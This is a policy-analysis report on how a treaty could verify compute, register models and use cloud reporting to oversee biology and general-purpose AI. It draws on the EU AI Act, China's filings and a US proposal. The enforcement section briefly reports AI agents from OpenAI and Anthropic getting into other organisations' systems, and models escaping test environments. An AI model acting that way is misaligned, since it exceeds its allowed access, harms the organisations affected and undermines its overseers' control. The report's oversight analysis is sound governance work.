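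The estimate of xTrimoPGLM-100B's training compute depends on the method, as it does for ESM-2. Its developers trained the model, which has 100 billion parameters, on about a trillion tokens, which gives 6 × 100 billion × 1 trillion = 6 × 10^23 FLOP. They also reported using 768 Nvidia A100 chips from January 18 to June 30, 2023. An A100 can do at most about 3.12 × 10^14 operations a second in the usual 16-bit format. If all the chips ran for the whole 163 days at 30 to 50% of that speed, which is typical for large training runs, the total would be between 1.0 × 10^24 and 1.7 × 10^24 FLOP. The first estimate is probably closer, because the chips may have been idle or slow for part of the time. Both estimates exceed the American threshold, but only the second reaches 10^24 FLOP, where the MIRI draft's ban starts.

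For models closer to the threshold, this uncertainty could determine whether a duty applies. Epoch AI's *Biology AI Models Documentation* gives the example of DNABERT, a small DNA model. Its training compute was estimated at 8.1 × 10^19 FLOP by counting operations and 1.4 × 10^20 FLOP from chip time, and Epoch AI recorded a value in between.

Their best grade of estimate, "confident", means a 90% chance that the true value is within a factor of three, while "likely" means within a factor of ten. A confident estimate of 5 × 10^22 FLOP therefore covers a range from about 1.7 × 10^22 to 1.5 × 10^23, which includes the biology threshold. Some of the dozen models estimated to be just below the threshold may have been above it.

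How soon the rest would cross depends on how fast training runs grow. The 2024 analysis found that the compute used for biological sequence models had grown by a factor of 8 to 10 a year over six years. At that rate, a model's successors would close a tenfold gap in about a year. Later work at Epoch AI allowed for a change in the trend and found that growth among the largest protein and DNA language models had slowed to a factor of about 3.7 a year since 2021, which would close the same gap in about 21 months. The later estimate is very uncertain (the range is 2.0 to 6.0) because it is based on only 18 models.

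### What counts as "primarily" biological

The same 2024 analysis found a larger problem in the word "primarily". Galactica-120B is a language model trained mostly on text but also on protein and gene databases. Its developers used over 10^23 operations to train it. The lower threshold probably did not apply because biological data was a minority of the training data, and the model was far below the general threshold.

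A bigger model could train on much more biological data without having to report under either threshold. Epoch AI estimated that public databases held about 7 billion distinct protein sequences. At an average of 200 tokens each, that is 1.4 trillion tokens. A language model trained with 10^25 FLOP typically processes about 10 trillion tokens, so all of these sequences together would make up only about 14% of its data. Such a model might match or beat a smaller, purely biological model that had to report.

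The order also did not specify how to measure the share. Suppose a developer has a billion proteins of 200 tokens each and 500 million text documents of 1,000 tokens each. Proteins make up two-thirds of the records but only 29% of the tokens. If the developer trains on the proteins three times and the text once, proteins make up 55% of the tokens processed. Each of these shares is a defensible way to judge whether the data was primarily biological.

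Fine-tuning makes the answer even less certain, as it did for TxGemma-Predict. Epoch AI gives the example of a version of the language model LLaMA-7B fine-tuned on instructions about proteins. This model could count as primarily biological only if it is judged by its last stage of training alone.

Under the American order, a developer with a mixed dataset was better off if its model did not count as biological, because the reporting threshold was then a thousand times higher. A treaty that exempted domain models would reverse this incentive, and the developer would choose whichever measure gave the higher share of biological data. "Primarily" would also be far too loose a test of narrowness, because it would let a company fill 49% of its dataset with general text. A treaty would do better to cap the amount of general text, counted in tokens processed over all stages of training, including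 any parent model's training.

"Sequence data" also describes the field poorly. In testimony to the US House of Representatives, Pannu (2025) described biological models as trained on sequences, structures, functions or images. A model trained on pictures of cells would fit that description but not the order's. NIST, the federal standards agency, used a broader category in October 2024 when it asked the public for information about "chem-bio AI models", which include small-molecule design tools and models trained on chemical data. Many drug-development models belong in that category, and the order's biology threshold would not have covered them at any size.

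### A census built from published papers

A treaty body might rely on what developers publish instead of requiring declarations. Epoch AI's later census of biology models released since September 2024, commissioned by the biosecurity funder Sentinel Bio, in effect tested this approach.

Its researchers searched two general indexes of scientific papers and a chemistry preprint server, using keywords for nine categories of model, and got about 34,000 results. A language model screened each title and abstract, labelling the paper yes, no or maybe on whether it described training a relevant model. The researchers kept the maybes, because missing a relevant paper would be worse than checking an extra one. A second pass used the full text. Another language model then extracted details of each AI model, such as its size, training data and any parent model.

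The census produced a database of 1,196 models, over three times as many as the 368 models from all years that Epoch AI's older dataset held in June 2025. That dataset was the source of the earlier figure of more than 360 biology models. The comparison is rough because the census also includes research agents and frontier language models, but most of the difference probably comes from a wider search. Epoch AI had warned in the older dataset's documentation that important models were missing. A treaty body that relied on the older count would have badly underestimated its workload.

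A person spending ten minutes on each paper would have needed about 5,700 hours to screen the 34,000 results. A treaty body using language models for the screening could repeat the search every few months at little cost and without asking developers for anything.

The census also describes the sector better than any official source:

- Universities made most of the models. Companies were much more prominent among the 72 that Epoch AI classed as notable because of their citations, their authors or their use.
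- Protein engineering and the design of small molecules made up nearly half of the database.
- Most models had between tens of millions and a few billion parameters.
- Developers had fine-tuned 253 of the models, about one in five, from existing ones. ESM-2 was the most common parent, with 58 descendants.

If a treaty body's staff had already examined ESM-2, they would know the starting point of 58 other models and could concentrate on what each developer had added. The next most common parents, ProtBERT, AlphaFold2 and ProtGPT2, are also protein models. A model built on a general language model, as TxGemma is, would be easy to spot in a list of parent models and would deserve a closer look.

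Papers are much less informative about size. Epoch AI has compute estimates for only a small subset of the 1,196 models, ranging from 10^17 to 10^24 FLOP. Because most models have no estimate, the census can't be used to compile a full list of those above 10^23 FLOP or any other threshold. The older dataset is more complete, with estimates for 147 of its 368 models, but the other 60% have none.

Outsiders could directly test the roughly 275 models (about 23%) whose weights had been released. Developers had shared the training data for about 550 models (46%), so an analyst could start to check the data claim for those without the developer's help. For the rest, the analyst would have only the paper's description of the data.

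The method has other gaps. The researchers manually checked only the 72 notable models and any reported safeguards, so almost everything else depends on a language model having read the paper correctly. They left out about 165 papers they would have had to buy. They had information on the developer's organisation for only 72% of the models, so the finding about universities is approximate.

The most serious gap is that a search of papers misses models that no one has written about. Epoch AI acknowledges that it has limited insight into what biotech and pharmaceutical companies build for their own use. These companies, which the treaty proposals would exempt, have the money for large training runs, valuable private data and a commercial reason to keep quiet.

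### What a duty to declare adds and costs

Declarations could fill that gap, at least for honest companies. A law could require a drug company to report models it never publishes. A declaration can also cover a planned training run, while a paper usually appears after training is over.

A reporting rule can also collect facts that researchers leave out of their papers. Only 2.3% of the models in the census came with a reported test for dangerous abilities, and 68% of the models with such a test were frontier language models. That leaves about nine models of other kinds out of more than a thousand. Executive Order 14110 would have required developers above the threshold to report the results of any such tests, which would at least have shown the government how many of those developers had not run any.

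A duty to declare also makes an undeclared training run a violation in itself, so an inspector who finds one does not have to show that the model is too general or too large. Inspectors under the Chemical Weapons Convention can similarly compare what they find at a chemical plant with the plant's declaration.

The time developers spend on declarations depends almost entirely on the form. The census covers roughly a year and a half, so the published sector produces about 800 models a year. If each took the 333 hours implied by the BIS estimate, developers would spend some 266,000 hours a year on paperwork, the full-time work of more than 130 people. A six-person lab would lose a sixth of one employee's year to declaring a single model. A two-hour form that asked for the developer, the parent model, the kinds of data and the estimated compute would take all developers a combined 1,600 hours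 a year.

A threshold would reduce the reporting burden further, but in biology it is hard to know where to set it. Epoch AI thinks progress in biological AI depends more on the amount and quality of data than on compute, and that this may be even more true of abilities someone could misuse. If so, a compute threshold is a weak way to find dangerous biology models. It makes more sense in a treaty about general-purpose AI, where size is a better guide to ability. Such a treaty would probably be better served by a short form for everyone, with detailed questions only for large training runs or models built from general-purpose ones, than by the US approach of requiring full reports above a threshold and none below it.

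### Nobody independently checks the reported compute

All of these benefits depend on the declarations being true. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) reviewed compute rules in the European Union and the United States and voluntary testing in the United Kingdom, and found that all three rely on figures that developers report themselves. None has an independent technical way to verify that a figure is accurate or that a developer has disclosed every relevant run.

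Ansari still credits Executive Order 14110 with showing that a government can administer compute reporting. That is fair for a handful of large technology companies, but the order is weak evidence that reporting would work for hundreds of biology labs. The separate survey for those labs was still only a plan in September 2024.

The order was based on the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that lets the president inspect a company's records and premises and take sworn testimony. The proposed rule used none of these powers and relied on emails and written answers. With at most 15 well-known companies to supervise, BIS may reasonably have expected to notice a large omission, but nobody would notice one missing protein model among hundreds.

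Outside estimates of compute are too imprecise to solve the problem. Suppose a company uses 1.5 × 10^23 FLOP and declares 9 × 10^22, just under the US reporting threshold. Even Epoch AI's best grade of estimate is accurate only to within a factor of three, so it could not show that the declaration was false. The estimates also rely on the developer's own account. The figure for DNABERT, for example, is based on the chips, training days and steps that its developers reported. A developer that wanted to hide a larger run could change those numbers too, and the outside estimate would then match the false declaration.

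A real check needs evidence that the developer does not control, such as electricity use. Large training runs draw a lot of power steadily for days or weeks, and facilities already meter it. But as Ansari notes, a power meter alone cannot distinguish AI training from other heavy computing, including climate simulation and molecular dynamics, which simulates how atoms and molecules move. Weather forecasters and drug companies run these simulations routinely, so an honest exempted developer would often look suspicious. No published study has measured how often these false alarms would occur.

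The chips would be a better source. Nvidia's H100 already has counters that record how many operations it performs, but they were built for debugging and the chip's owner can access them through its firmware. Ansari therefore considers them weak evidence if the owner is determined to cheat. Tamper-resistant meters would take an estimated 18 months to 4 years to develop and another 4 years to spread widely enough to be useful. Even then, they would confirm only the size claim, because a protein model and a chatbot that used the same number of operations would produce the same reading.

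## Model registration: how the European Union and China decide which models to record

An authority needs records on the models themselves to tell a protein model from a chatbot. It also needs a rule for which models to record, since students and hobbyists train small ones all the time. The European Union and China both have such a rule in force. The EU's rule depends mainly on how general a model is, which is close to what a treaty body would have to decide. China's depends on whether a service is open to the public and could sway public opinion.

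### The EU's test of generality

The AI Act, the EU's main law on AI, entered into force in August 2024. Article 3(63) defines a general-purpose AI model as one that "displays significant generality", can competently do a wide range of distinct tasks, and can be built into many other products. The definition excludes models that developers use only for research, development or prototyping before putting them on the market.

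This doesn't specify how many tasks make a wide range. The European Commission, which alone enforces these rules, concluded that it could not draw up a precise list of tasks. Its *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) set a two-part test instead. Unless there is reason to think otherwise, a model counts as general-purpose if its training took more than 10^23 FLOP and it can either generate language (text or speech) or turn text into images or video. Computer code counts as text.

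The Commission chose 10^23 FLOP because developers typically use about that much to train a model with one billion parameters on a large amount of data. By the usual formula, such a run would process about 17 trillion tokens. The Commission's annex lists eight reference models with 0.6 to 3.8 billion parameters. PPC Land's *Commission releases AI Act guidelines and Meta won't sign code of practice* gives their range as 7.5 × 10^22 to 6.5 × 10^23 FLOP, so the examples fall on both sides of the threshold.

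The draft guidelines set the threshold at 10^22 FLOP, as the law firm Freshfields points out. The Commission raised it after deciding that the Act should not cover models like the smaller ones among its examples, which academic groups and research non-profits had trained purely for research. A treaty could spare small research groups in the same way, but the treaty body would then have no record of any small general models they trained. Even the higher threshold covers many models. In mid-2025, The Stack's *Not sure if you've developed a general purpose AI model or not* cited an Epoch AI count of at least 201 models above 10^23 FLOP and another 126 that might be.

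The Commission picked language because a model can use it to communicate, store knowledge and reason, and no other kind of output brings such a wide range of abilities. This second half of the test separates the EU's approach from the American order and the MIRI draft, which both rely on FLOP regardless of what the model produces.

### The models the Commission excludes

The two-part test has exceptions. A model that passes it is not general-purpose if it can do only a narrow set of tasks, and a model that fails it can still be general-purpose if it is unusually versatile. The guidelines illustrate the first exception with models trained for one purpose using 10^24 FLOP, ten times the threshold.

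| Model trained only to | Passes the two-part test? | Result if it can do nothing else well |
| --- | --- | --- |
| transcribe speech | yes, it writes text | excluded |
| read text aloud | yes, it produces speech | excluded |
| sharpen images or fill in missing parts | yes, according to the Commission | excluded |
| make music from prompts and lyrics | yes, it sings words | excluded |
| make sound effects | yes, but its speech is poor | excluded |
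| play chess or video games | no | excluded |
| model weather or physical systems | no | excluded |

The test covers models that turn text into images, but the Commission treats an image-sharpening tool as passing even though it starts from another image. This doesn't change the result, since the tool does only one thing. The discrepancy suggests, though, that developers and regulators could disagree about the easier half of the test too.

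A bigger difficulty is that nearly every example in the guidelines is conditional. The transcription model is outside the rules if it can competently do only a narrow set of tasks, but the guidelines don't set a number of tasks or a test score that would settle this. If a company's transcription model also translates, summarises meetings and answers questions about them, the company can't tell from the guidelines at what point it has become a general assistant. The Commission may use benchmarks for this in future.

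### A protein model, a weather model and a chemistry assistant

ESM3, which generates protein sequences and structures, took over 10^24 FLOP to train, well above the compute threshold. Protein sequences can be written as strings of letters, but they cannot be used to discuss or plan things as language can, so the Commission's reason for singling out language does not apply. ESM3 is therefore almost certainly not a general-purpose model under the Act. Under the MIRI draft, the same training run would need a special exemption, and Executive Order 14110 would have required a report. The EU's result is the most sensible of the three for a treaty that aims to control general-purpose AI.

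A weather model is even easier to classify, because the Commission uses one as an example. A company could train it with 10^24 FLOP without taking on the duties of a general-purpose model provider, as long as the model handles only weather.

TxGemma, the chemistry assistant, writes text, so the second half of the test does not exclude it. Its general knowledge came from Gemma-2, and the fine-tuning took only about 1.1 × 10^22 FLOP. Whether anyone has duties for TxGemma depends on who did the fine-tuning. Under the guidelines, a model's lifecycle begins with its main training run, and any later changes by the same developer are part of the same model. Google made both Gemma-2 and TxGemma, so TxGemma would probably count as a later stage of a general-purpose model. If an unrelated drug company had fine-tuned Gemma-2 in the same way, a separate rule would apply.

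### The one-third rule for fine-tuned models

Someone who modifies another developer's general-purpose model becomes the provider of a new one only if the change is significant. The European Commission's rough test is whether the modification used more than a third as much compute as the original model. A modifier who neither knows nor can estimate the original's compute instead uses a third of the compute threshold for that type of model, which is about 3.3 × 10^22 FLOP for an ordinary general-purpose model and 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP for one of the most advanced.

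The rule sets its threshold relative to the original model's training compute because training a larger model on the same amount of new data takes more compute. If fine-tuning adjusts the whole model, the number of parameters cancels out, and a third of the compute means roughly a third of the tokens. TxGemma's fine-tuning used 67 billion tokens, so it would have exceeded the threshold only if the original model had been trained on fewer than about 200 billion. Developers usually train language models of this size on trillions. TxGemma's fine-tuning compute would also be a third of the fallback threshold.

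The unrelated drug company would therefore have no duties as the provider of a general-purpose model, whether its model was TxGemma-Chat, which kept nearly all of Gemma-2's general knowledge, or TxGemma-Predict, which lost much of it. Nobody would have to consider whether either model was narrow. The Commission expects that few modifications currently meet the rule, and a company whose modification did would only have to document its own changes.

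This is reasonable for the EU's purposes, because the Act is meant to make some company responsible for each general-purpose model and Google is already responsible for Gemma-2. But a treaty body would want to know what the drug company had made, and about one in five biology models are fine-tuned from existing ones.

The rule would also permit a lot of further training. Training DeepSeek-R1 took about 4 × 10^24 FLOP, so another company could add 1.3 × 10^24 FLOP before it became a provider. That is 13 times the limit on further training in the MIRI draft. A treaty body would do better to record every fine-tuned model with a general-purpose parent, however little compute the fine-tuning took, and check more closely only those that kept their general abilities.

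### Notice and rebuttal above 10^25 FLOP

The developer of a general-purpose model trained with less than 10^25 FLOP must keep technical documents ready in case the Commission asks for them, publish a summary of the training data and have a copyright policy. It doesn't have to notify the Commission about the model unless the Commission has classed the model among the most advanced for another reason.

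The Act presumes that a general-purpose model is among the most advanced and poses a "systemic risk" if its training used more than 10^25 FLOP in total. The developer must notify the Commission within two weeks of the model crossing the threshold or of learning that it will. Under the guidelines, companies should estimate the total before the main training run, since they reserve computing power well in advance. The Commission may therefore receive the notice before the model exists.

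The developer must give the estimated compute to two significant figures and describe how it worked out the estimate. The annex allows estimates based either on the hardware or on the model's architecture. For ESM-2, these two methods gave answers that differed by a factor of four. The same disagreement could come up here, but the Commission would at least know which method the developer had used.

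The developer can attach arguments to its notification that its model is not among the most advanced despite its size. The European Commission puts the burden of proof on the developer and wants test results, or forecasts of them, and details such as the architecture, the training data and the kinds of input and output. An argument that the developer has added safeguards doesn't count. The developer's duties continue while the Commission decides, and end if it accepts the arguments. After that, the developer must notify the Commission again if the facts change substantially, and the Commission can then reverse its decision.

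This would be a good procedure for deciding whether a model is narrow, but the EU does not use it for that. The notice applies only to general-purpose models. A company that trained a protein model with 2 × 10^25 FLOP could conclude that the model was not general-purpose and, under a literal reading of the rules, would then have nothing to notify or rebut.

### Who checks that a model is narrow

In the EU, the developer first decides for itself whether its model is narrow, using the Act's definition and the European Commission's guidelines. If it decides that the model is narrow, it does not have to tell anyone. The Commission wanted conditions that were "simple to check" because so many developers have to make this assessment. The guidelines don't bind developers, and only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act definitively, but the Commission will base its enforcement on the guidelines.

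The Commission can check the judgement afterwards if something draws its attention to the model. Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* lists three new ways this can happen: a complaint tool, a whistleblower tool and a reporting channel for companies that build on other developers' models. All three depend on someone outside the Commission who has seen the model and has a reason to object. A chatbot with a million users would attract such people, but the only people who see a model on a drug company's own servers might be staff who are happy with it.

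A treaty could fix this with fairly little effort by requiring the rebuttal procedure whenever a developer relies on an exception. ESM3's developer would not have to file anything under a language test, because the model does not meet it. A company with a large text-generating model that it considered narrow would have to submit its reasons and test results, accept the burden of proof and report later changes. This would limit the paperwork to doubtful cases and give the treaty body a written claim to compare with tests of the model.

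### Enforcement since August 2026

The rules for general-purpose models have applied since 2 August 2025, but the Commission could not enforce them until a year later. Models already on the market when the rules began to apply, including Gemma-2 and TxGemma, have until 2 August 2027 to comply.

Under the new powers listed in *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations*, the Commission can demand information, get access to a model for testing, require measures to reduce risk, fine a company up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover, and have a model restricted, withdrawn or recalled. It prefers to start with "technical compliance dialogues" and use these powers when talking is not enough. Stan (2026) reported in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* that the unit that evaluates models had 36 staff. If they also had to examine the roughly 800 biology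 models that developers publish each year, each person would have about 22 to examine, or roughly one every two weeks, in addition to their work on chatbots.

The AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models, sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August 2026, according to Mätzler. Developers of the most advanced models got additional questions. *Bruselas manda sus primeras cartas del AI Act* (2026), from the Spanish site TIC's en la Web, reported more than thirty recipients, a figure to treat with some caution. It also described a separate set of questions on copyright and training data.

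By October the best-known cases involved OpenAI and Anthropic, whose AI agents had got into other organisations' systems. Constantin (2026), in *‘AI must remain under human direction’*, relays a report that both companies had voluntarily given the AI Office documents, which the office found insufficient, and that it then sent formal requests. Lawyers disagree about whether the Act applies, because it excludes models used for research and development before they reach the market. Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) raises the same doubt about models that escape from a test environment.

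A drug company could make this argument about a model that it never sells and uses only to look for new drugs. The guidelines treat internal use as putting a model on the market if the internal process is essential for providing a product or service to others, or affects people's rights. It is unclear whether early drug discovery meets either condition. To cover such models, a treaty would have to make its duties apply when a company trains or possesses a model, since the company may never sell it.

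Reports of the first requests concern companies that everyone agrees make general-purpose models, so they don't yet show how the Commission would handle a developer that wrongly considered its model narrow. It is also unclear how complete the Commission's own records are. *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf* (Cornelißen, 2026) notes that the Commission declined to comment on which model versions were available in the EU. The Commission may well have known, but a treaty body's inspectors would need a list of those versions.

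The EU has also amended the Act through the AI Omnibus, which postpones the rules for high-risk AI systems to December 2027, or August 2028 for systems that are part of regulated products (Help Net Security, *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope*, 2026). From 2 December 2026, it also bans systems that generate child sexual abuse material or non-consensual sexually explicit content. The high-risk rules depend on how people use a system, so they are separate from the test of generality.

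### China's filing system

China built its system in stages. Latham & Watkins' *China Introduces Rules for AI Companion and Emotional Interaction Services* dates the rules on recommendation algorithms to March 2022, those on "deep synthesis" (AI-generated or AI-altered media) to January 2023, and those on generative AI to August 2023. The Cyberspace Administration of China, the country's internet regulator, and its local offices run the filings.

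In China, a company has to file if its service can influence public opinion or mobilise people, however general or narrow the model is. The generative AI measures exempt companies, universities and research institutes that develop or use the technology without offering it to the public in mainland China. A laboratory's in-house protein model would therefore not appear in the filing system. A public chemistry chatbot built on Gemma-2 might, because of its audience rather than its base model.

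For a recommendation algorithm, the company files within 10 working days of launching the service, and the regulator has 30 working days to register a complete filing. For a generative AI service, the company files before launch and includes a safety assessment, and the process generally takes several months.

The tests are demanding, but they have little to do with narrowness, since a general chatbot can pass them and a narrow model can fail. TC260-003, a technical document that a Chinese standards committee published in February 2024, calls for a bank of at least 2,000 test questions covering 31 safety risks. Assessors draw at least 1,000 of them at random, and at least 90% of the model's answers must be acceptable. The model must also refuse at least 95% of the questions it should refuse and no more than 5% of those it should answer. Reviewers read at least 4,000 randomly chosen items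 of training data, of which 96% must be free of illegal or harmful content.

The number of registrations is more relevant to a treaty. MLex's *China's generative AI registry expands as filings, registrations surge in 2025* (2026) reports that 446 generative AI services completed the national filing in 2025, bringing the total to 748. Local offices registered another 330 applications that call a filed model, for a total of 435. Companies completed another 120 filings and 95 local registrations in the first four months of 2026, according to figures in Digital Policy Alert's *Cyberspace Administration issued filing information for generative AI services* and its entry for March and April. This brought the totals to 868 services and 530 applications by the end of April.

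China recorded 776 entries in 2025, close to the roughly 800 biology models that developers publish worldwide each year. One government can evidently process that many, even with far more testing than a simple register would need. But China has local offices throughout the country to do this work, and a treaty body would start with none.

The separate registration of applications is also worth copying. A company that builds on a filed model through its interface can register locally instead of repeating the full national filing, and the regulator can see which model the application depends on. A treaty register could have a short form for models derived from a parent it has already examined, such as ESM-2.

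China's enforcement relies on the services being public. According to Chambers' *Cybersecurity 2026* (2026), the regulator can take down public services that have not filed, particularly those with many users, and app stores must check that a service complies before listing it. The app store check is easy to enforce because anyone who wants customers has to go through the stores. No comparable check exists for a model that a company uses only internally.

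### What a treaty register would record

*Verification for International AI Governance*, by Harack, Trager and colleagues, describes a model registry as a database that would let an authority recognise a model later and see how it has been tested. Each entry could hold a fingerprint of the model, its maker, the tests done on it and their results, and its total training compute, including that of every earlier model that went into it. Counting the earlier models' compute would settle the ambiguity over parent models that affects both TxGemma and the MIRI draft.

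The simplest fingerprint is a cryptographic hash, a short code that a standard program calculates from a file. A common version has 64 characters, whatever the size of the file. Changing a single weight produces a completely different code, and nobody can recover the weights from the code, so a drug company could register a model without handing it over. The calculation is also quick. A model with 27 billion parameters, stored at two bytes each, takes up 54 gigabytes. An ordinary server that reads half a gigabyte a second can hash it in about two minutes.

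An inspector visiting the company could run the same program on the model files there and look up the resulting hashes in the register. A match shows that a file is identical to the registered model, but a mismatch shows very little. Developers often convert a finished model to a shorter number format so that it runs faster, and the converted model has a different hash even though it behaves almost identically. Unless the register could record a hash for every format in use, honest laboratories would regularly fail this check.

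The hash also doesn't show which model a company's chips are running. Harack and colleagues propose checking this with "model fingerprint attestation". An inspector's system would send a chip a random problem that it could solve only by using the registered model's weights, and the chip would have about 50 milliseconds to answer. Loading a different model takes at least several seconds, so a chip that answers in time must already have had the registered model in memory. The treaty body could check the answers afterwards in a neutral computing centre that had a copy of the model. It could challenge all declared chips at once to stop one chip from answering for another.

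Nobody has yet designed a suitable problem, and Harack and colleagues leave this to future work. The scheme would suit a large data centre much better than a university lab that switches between models all day. It also loses the main advantage of the hash, because the neutral centre would need the company's weights. Harack and colleagues suggest a simpler alternative in which each chip logs which models are loaded onto it and when. That could work for a small laboratory, but they doubt that anyone could make the log secure without relying on a secret key inside the chip.

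A register entry should also name the data sources and the parent model, because neither can be determined from a hash. For text-generating models, the EU's public summary of training content is a possible starting point. Harack and colleagues suggest setting firm rules on how the types of training data must relate to a model's declared uses, and treating any mismatch as a reason for alarm. They proposed this for large systems assembled from several smaller models, but it also suits exempted developers well. For example, a protein company that listed 10 trillion tokens of web text would need to explain why it used them.

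They are more pessimistic about distillation, in which a developer trains a model on another model's output. A declared dataset of "chemistry questions and answers" might have come from chemists or from a frontier chatbot. Proving its origin would require tracking all output from large models, which they consider probably infeasible. The developer's word would often be the only evidence for this part of the entry.

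### New versions, open weights and missing models

Models change much more often than chemical plants or missiles. If each of the 800 biology models published in a year were updated monthly, the register would receive 9,600 new fingerprints a year from these models alone. At ten minutes per filing, developers would spend 1,600 hours on updates, the same time as a two-hour form for each original entry would take. That workload is manageable, but reviewing every version afresh would not be. If each review took as long as a Chinese generative AI filing, a lab that retrained every month would never have approval for its current model.

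The EU treats all of a developer's later work on a model as part of the same model, and the developer keeps its documents up to date. This saves a lot of paperwork but would let a narrow model become general under its original entry. A treaty could keep one entry per model, add a fingerprint for each version the developer deploys, and require a new review only when the developer changes the parent model, adds a new kind of data or greatly increases the compute.

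Harack and colleagues also warn that a state could overwhelm a verification system with too many complicated declarations. They suggest the agreement limit the number of declarations, their complexity, or both. A limit on complexity would be better for small developers, since a limit on number would disadvantage labs that retrain often for good scientific reasons.

Registration is easier in one way when developers publish their weights, because the treaty body can download the file, calculate the hash and test the model without the developer's help. But anyone else can also download the model and fine-tune it. Fine-tuning changes the hash, and the original developer usually doesn't know who has modified the model or how. The duty to register would have to fall on whoever made the change, and many of those people would be students who had never heard of the treaty.

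The European Commission excuses developers of open models from preparing technical documents for regulators, on the grounds that openness already provides transparency. This exemption does not cover the most advanced models. Developers of open models still need a copyright policy and a public summary of the training data, because published weights reveal little about the data or how the developer handles copyright. A treaty body would need the summary for the same reason.

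The hardest gap to close is a model that nobody registers. Leaving it out would be a violation, as with any missing declaration, but someone would still have to find the model. The EU and China mostly learn of unregistered models when customers, competitors or app stores come across them, and a drug company's private model has no customers. If the company trained it on rented chips, however, the cloud provider has a record of the rental.

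## Cloud reporting: the US proposal to make providers identify customers who train AI

A rental record shows who paid for the chips and for how many hours. MAGIC would rely on cloud providers to use such information to block training runs above its limit. In January 2024 the US Commerce Department proposed making cloud providers verify their foreign customers' identities and report those who trained large AI models. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Taking Additional Steps To Address the National Emergency* (2024) contains the full text of the proposed rule and estimates its costs.

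The proposal was based on two executive orders. The first, from January 2021, told the Commerce Department to make providers verify foreign customers' identities, because foreign hackers were renting American servers for attacks and moving to other servers before investigators could trace them. Executive Order 14110 added the reports on AI training out of concern that a foreign customer might use rented chips to build a model that helps with cyberattacks. A treaty body would need much of the same information.

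### Checking who the customer is

The proposal would have required a provider to collect a foreign customer's name, address, source of payment, email address and telephone number before opening an account. The provider would also have had to log the IP addresses from which the customer managed the account, with dates and times. It could have chosen how to verify this information, as long as it formed a "reasonable belief" about who the customer was. It would have had to keep the records for two years after the customer closed or last used the account.

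If the customer was a company, the provider also had to identify its beneficial owners, meaning anyone who exercised substantial control over it or owned at least 25% of it. This would help a treaty body, because a drug company might rent chips through three subsidiaries, and the body could add up their use only if it knew they had the same owner. Ownership information would help less with universities, because a university has no owners and its account may serve two hundred research groups. The provider would see one very large customer, even if no group had trained anything above 10^22 FLOP.

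The rule imposed no further duties for an account once the provider had established that the customer and all its beneficial owners were US persons, a term that included any company formed under American law and anyone located in the country. An American drug company could therefore have trained a model of any size on rented chips without being reported. A treaty would have to drop this exception, because the treaty would apply to every member state's own developers.

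Many customers rent computing power from a reseller, which rents it from a larger provider, so the chips' owner may know only the reseller. The proposal gave American resellers the same duties as other providers, although they could adopt the original provider's procedures. It also required providers to make sure that foreign resellers checked their customers, and to drop a reseller within 30 days if they knew that it had not fixed its failings. The bureau could not estimate the number of foreign resellers, because only the providers knew it.

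### What a training report would have contained

A provider that knew of a reportable training run had 15 days to tell the Commerce Department. "Knowledge" included being aware that such a run was highly probable, so a provider could not escape the duty by ignoring obvious signs. A foreign reseller had 15 days to report to the provider, and the provider had to pass the report on to the department within 30 days of the transaction.

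The report covered the customer's identity, the estimated number of operations, the expected start and end dates, and the main type of chip. The provider also had to describe how the customer protected the finished model's weights and list any thefts or leaks in the previous four years. The form had no field for the subject of the training data or the purpose of the model, so it would not have helped anyone tell a protein model from a chatbot.

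The proposal left the threshold to later rules. Executive Order 14110 had set an interim threshold of 10^26 operations for the cloud reports, and its lower threshold for biology applied only to developers' own reports. Training ESM3 took only about a hundredth of 10^26 operations, so the cloud reports would have been nearly useless for monitoring exempted developers. A treaty could require the same kind of report at a lower threshold.

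Some of the bureau's worked examples would also suit a treaty. In one, an American company agrees to train a model for a foreign customer, and the planned model does not meet the conditions for reporting. Changes during training give the company reason to believe that the model will meet them, so it must then report. A treaty could apply the same rule to a protein project that grew into a general one. The company in the example would notice the change because it does the training itself, but an ordinary provider rents out the machines and may never learn what the customer has changed. Another example covers an investor who pays a foreign company partly in computing credits. That matters for biotech startups, which often get their computing this way and may never receive a normal bill.

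### Costs and objections

The bureau estimated that the whole rule would cost industry between $270,672 and $171.7 million a year, with one-time costs spread over ten years. The range is wide because nobody knew how many resellers there were. The low estimate counts 25 providers, and the high one adds all 1,812 telecommunications resellers in the United States, most of which the bureau did not expect the rule to affect. The average annual cost per firm is about $11,000 in the low estimate and $93,000 in the high one.

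The bureau expected a provider to need 20 minutes to identify a customer and another 20 to report a training run. If all of the roughly 800 biology models published each year were trained on rented chips, and each needed one report, providers would spend about 267 hours a year on these reports. The detailed surveys that the bureau proposed for frontier developers would take a thousand times as long for the same number of models. Developers would also have to fill in those surveys themselves, whereas providers would file the cloud reports, so cloud reporting would add very little work for a six-person lab.

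Someone in the government would have to read the reports, though. The bureau assumed that two officials would spend ten hours each on every notification, which for 800 models would be 16,000 hours, or eight full-time staff. (It gave the government's cost as $409,200 for 500 notifications, but its stated hours and wages multiply to $1,023,000.)

The industry objected strongly. The i2Coalition (2024), which represents internet infrastructure companies, wrote of "grave concerns" and "fatal flaws", and expected the rule to harm a wide range of companies, users' privacy worldwide and American national security. In an earlier consultation, some companies had warned that determined criminals would get past the identity checks and that foreign customers would move to providers in other countries.

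A treaty that most countries joined would largely remove the worry about customers moving elsewhere. Fake identities are also less of a problem with drug companies and universities, which normally rent under their own names. The privacy objection would remain, because a report that a company has just started a large training run could be useful to a competitor even if it contains nothing about the data.

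Cloud reporting has the advantage that a treaty body could cover much of the rented computing by dealing with a few companies that already have compliance departments. The bureau found that four large providers dominated the cloud market.

### From customer checks to chip exports

The proposal never became a final rule. AGORA's *AI Cloud KYC Proposed Rule (Department of Commerce)* lists it as not finalised, and frtracker.app's *Taking Additional Steps To Address the National Emergency* (2024) shows no matching final rule. In January 2025, President Trump revoked Executive Order 14110, which was the basis for the training reports. The identity checks were based on the 2021 order, which that revocation did not affect.

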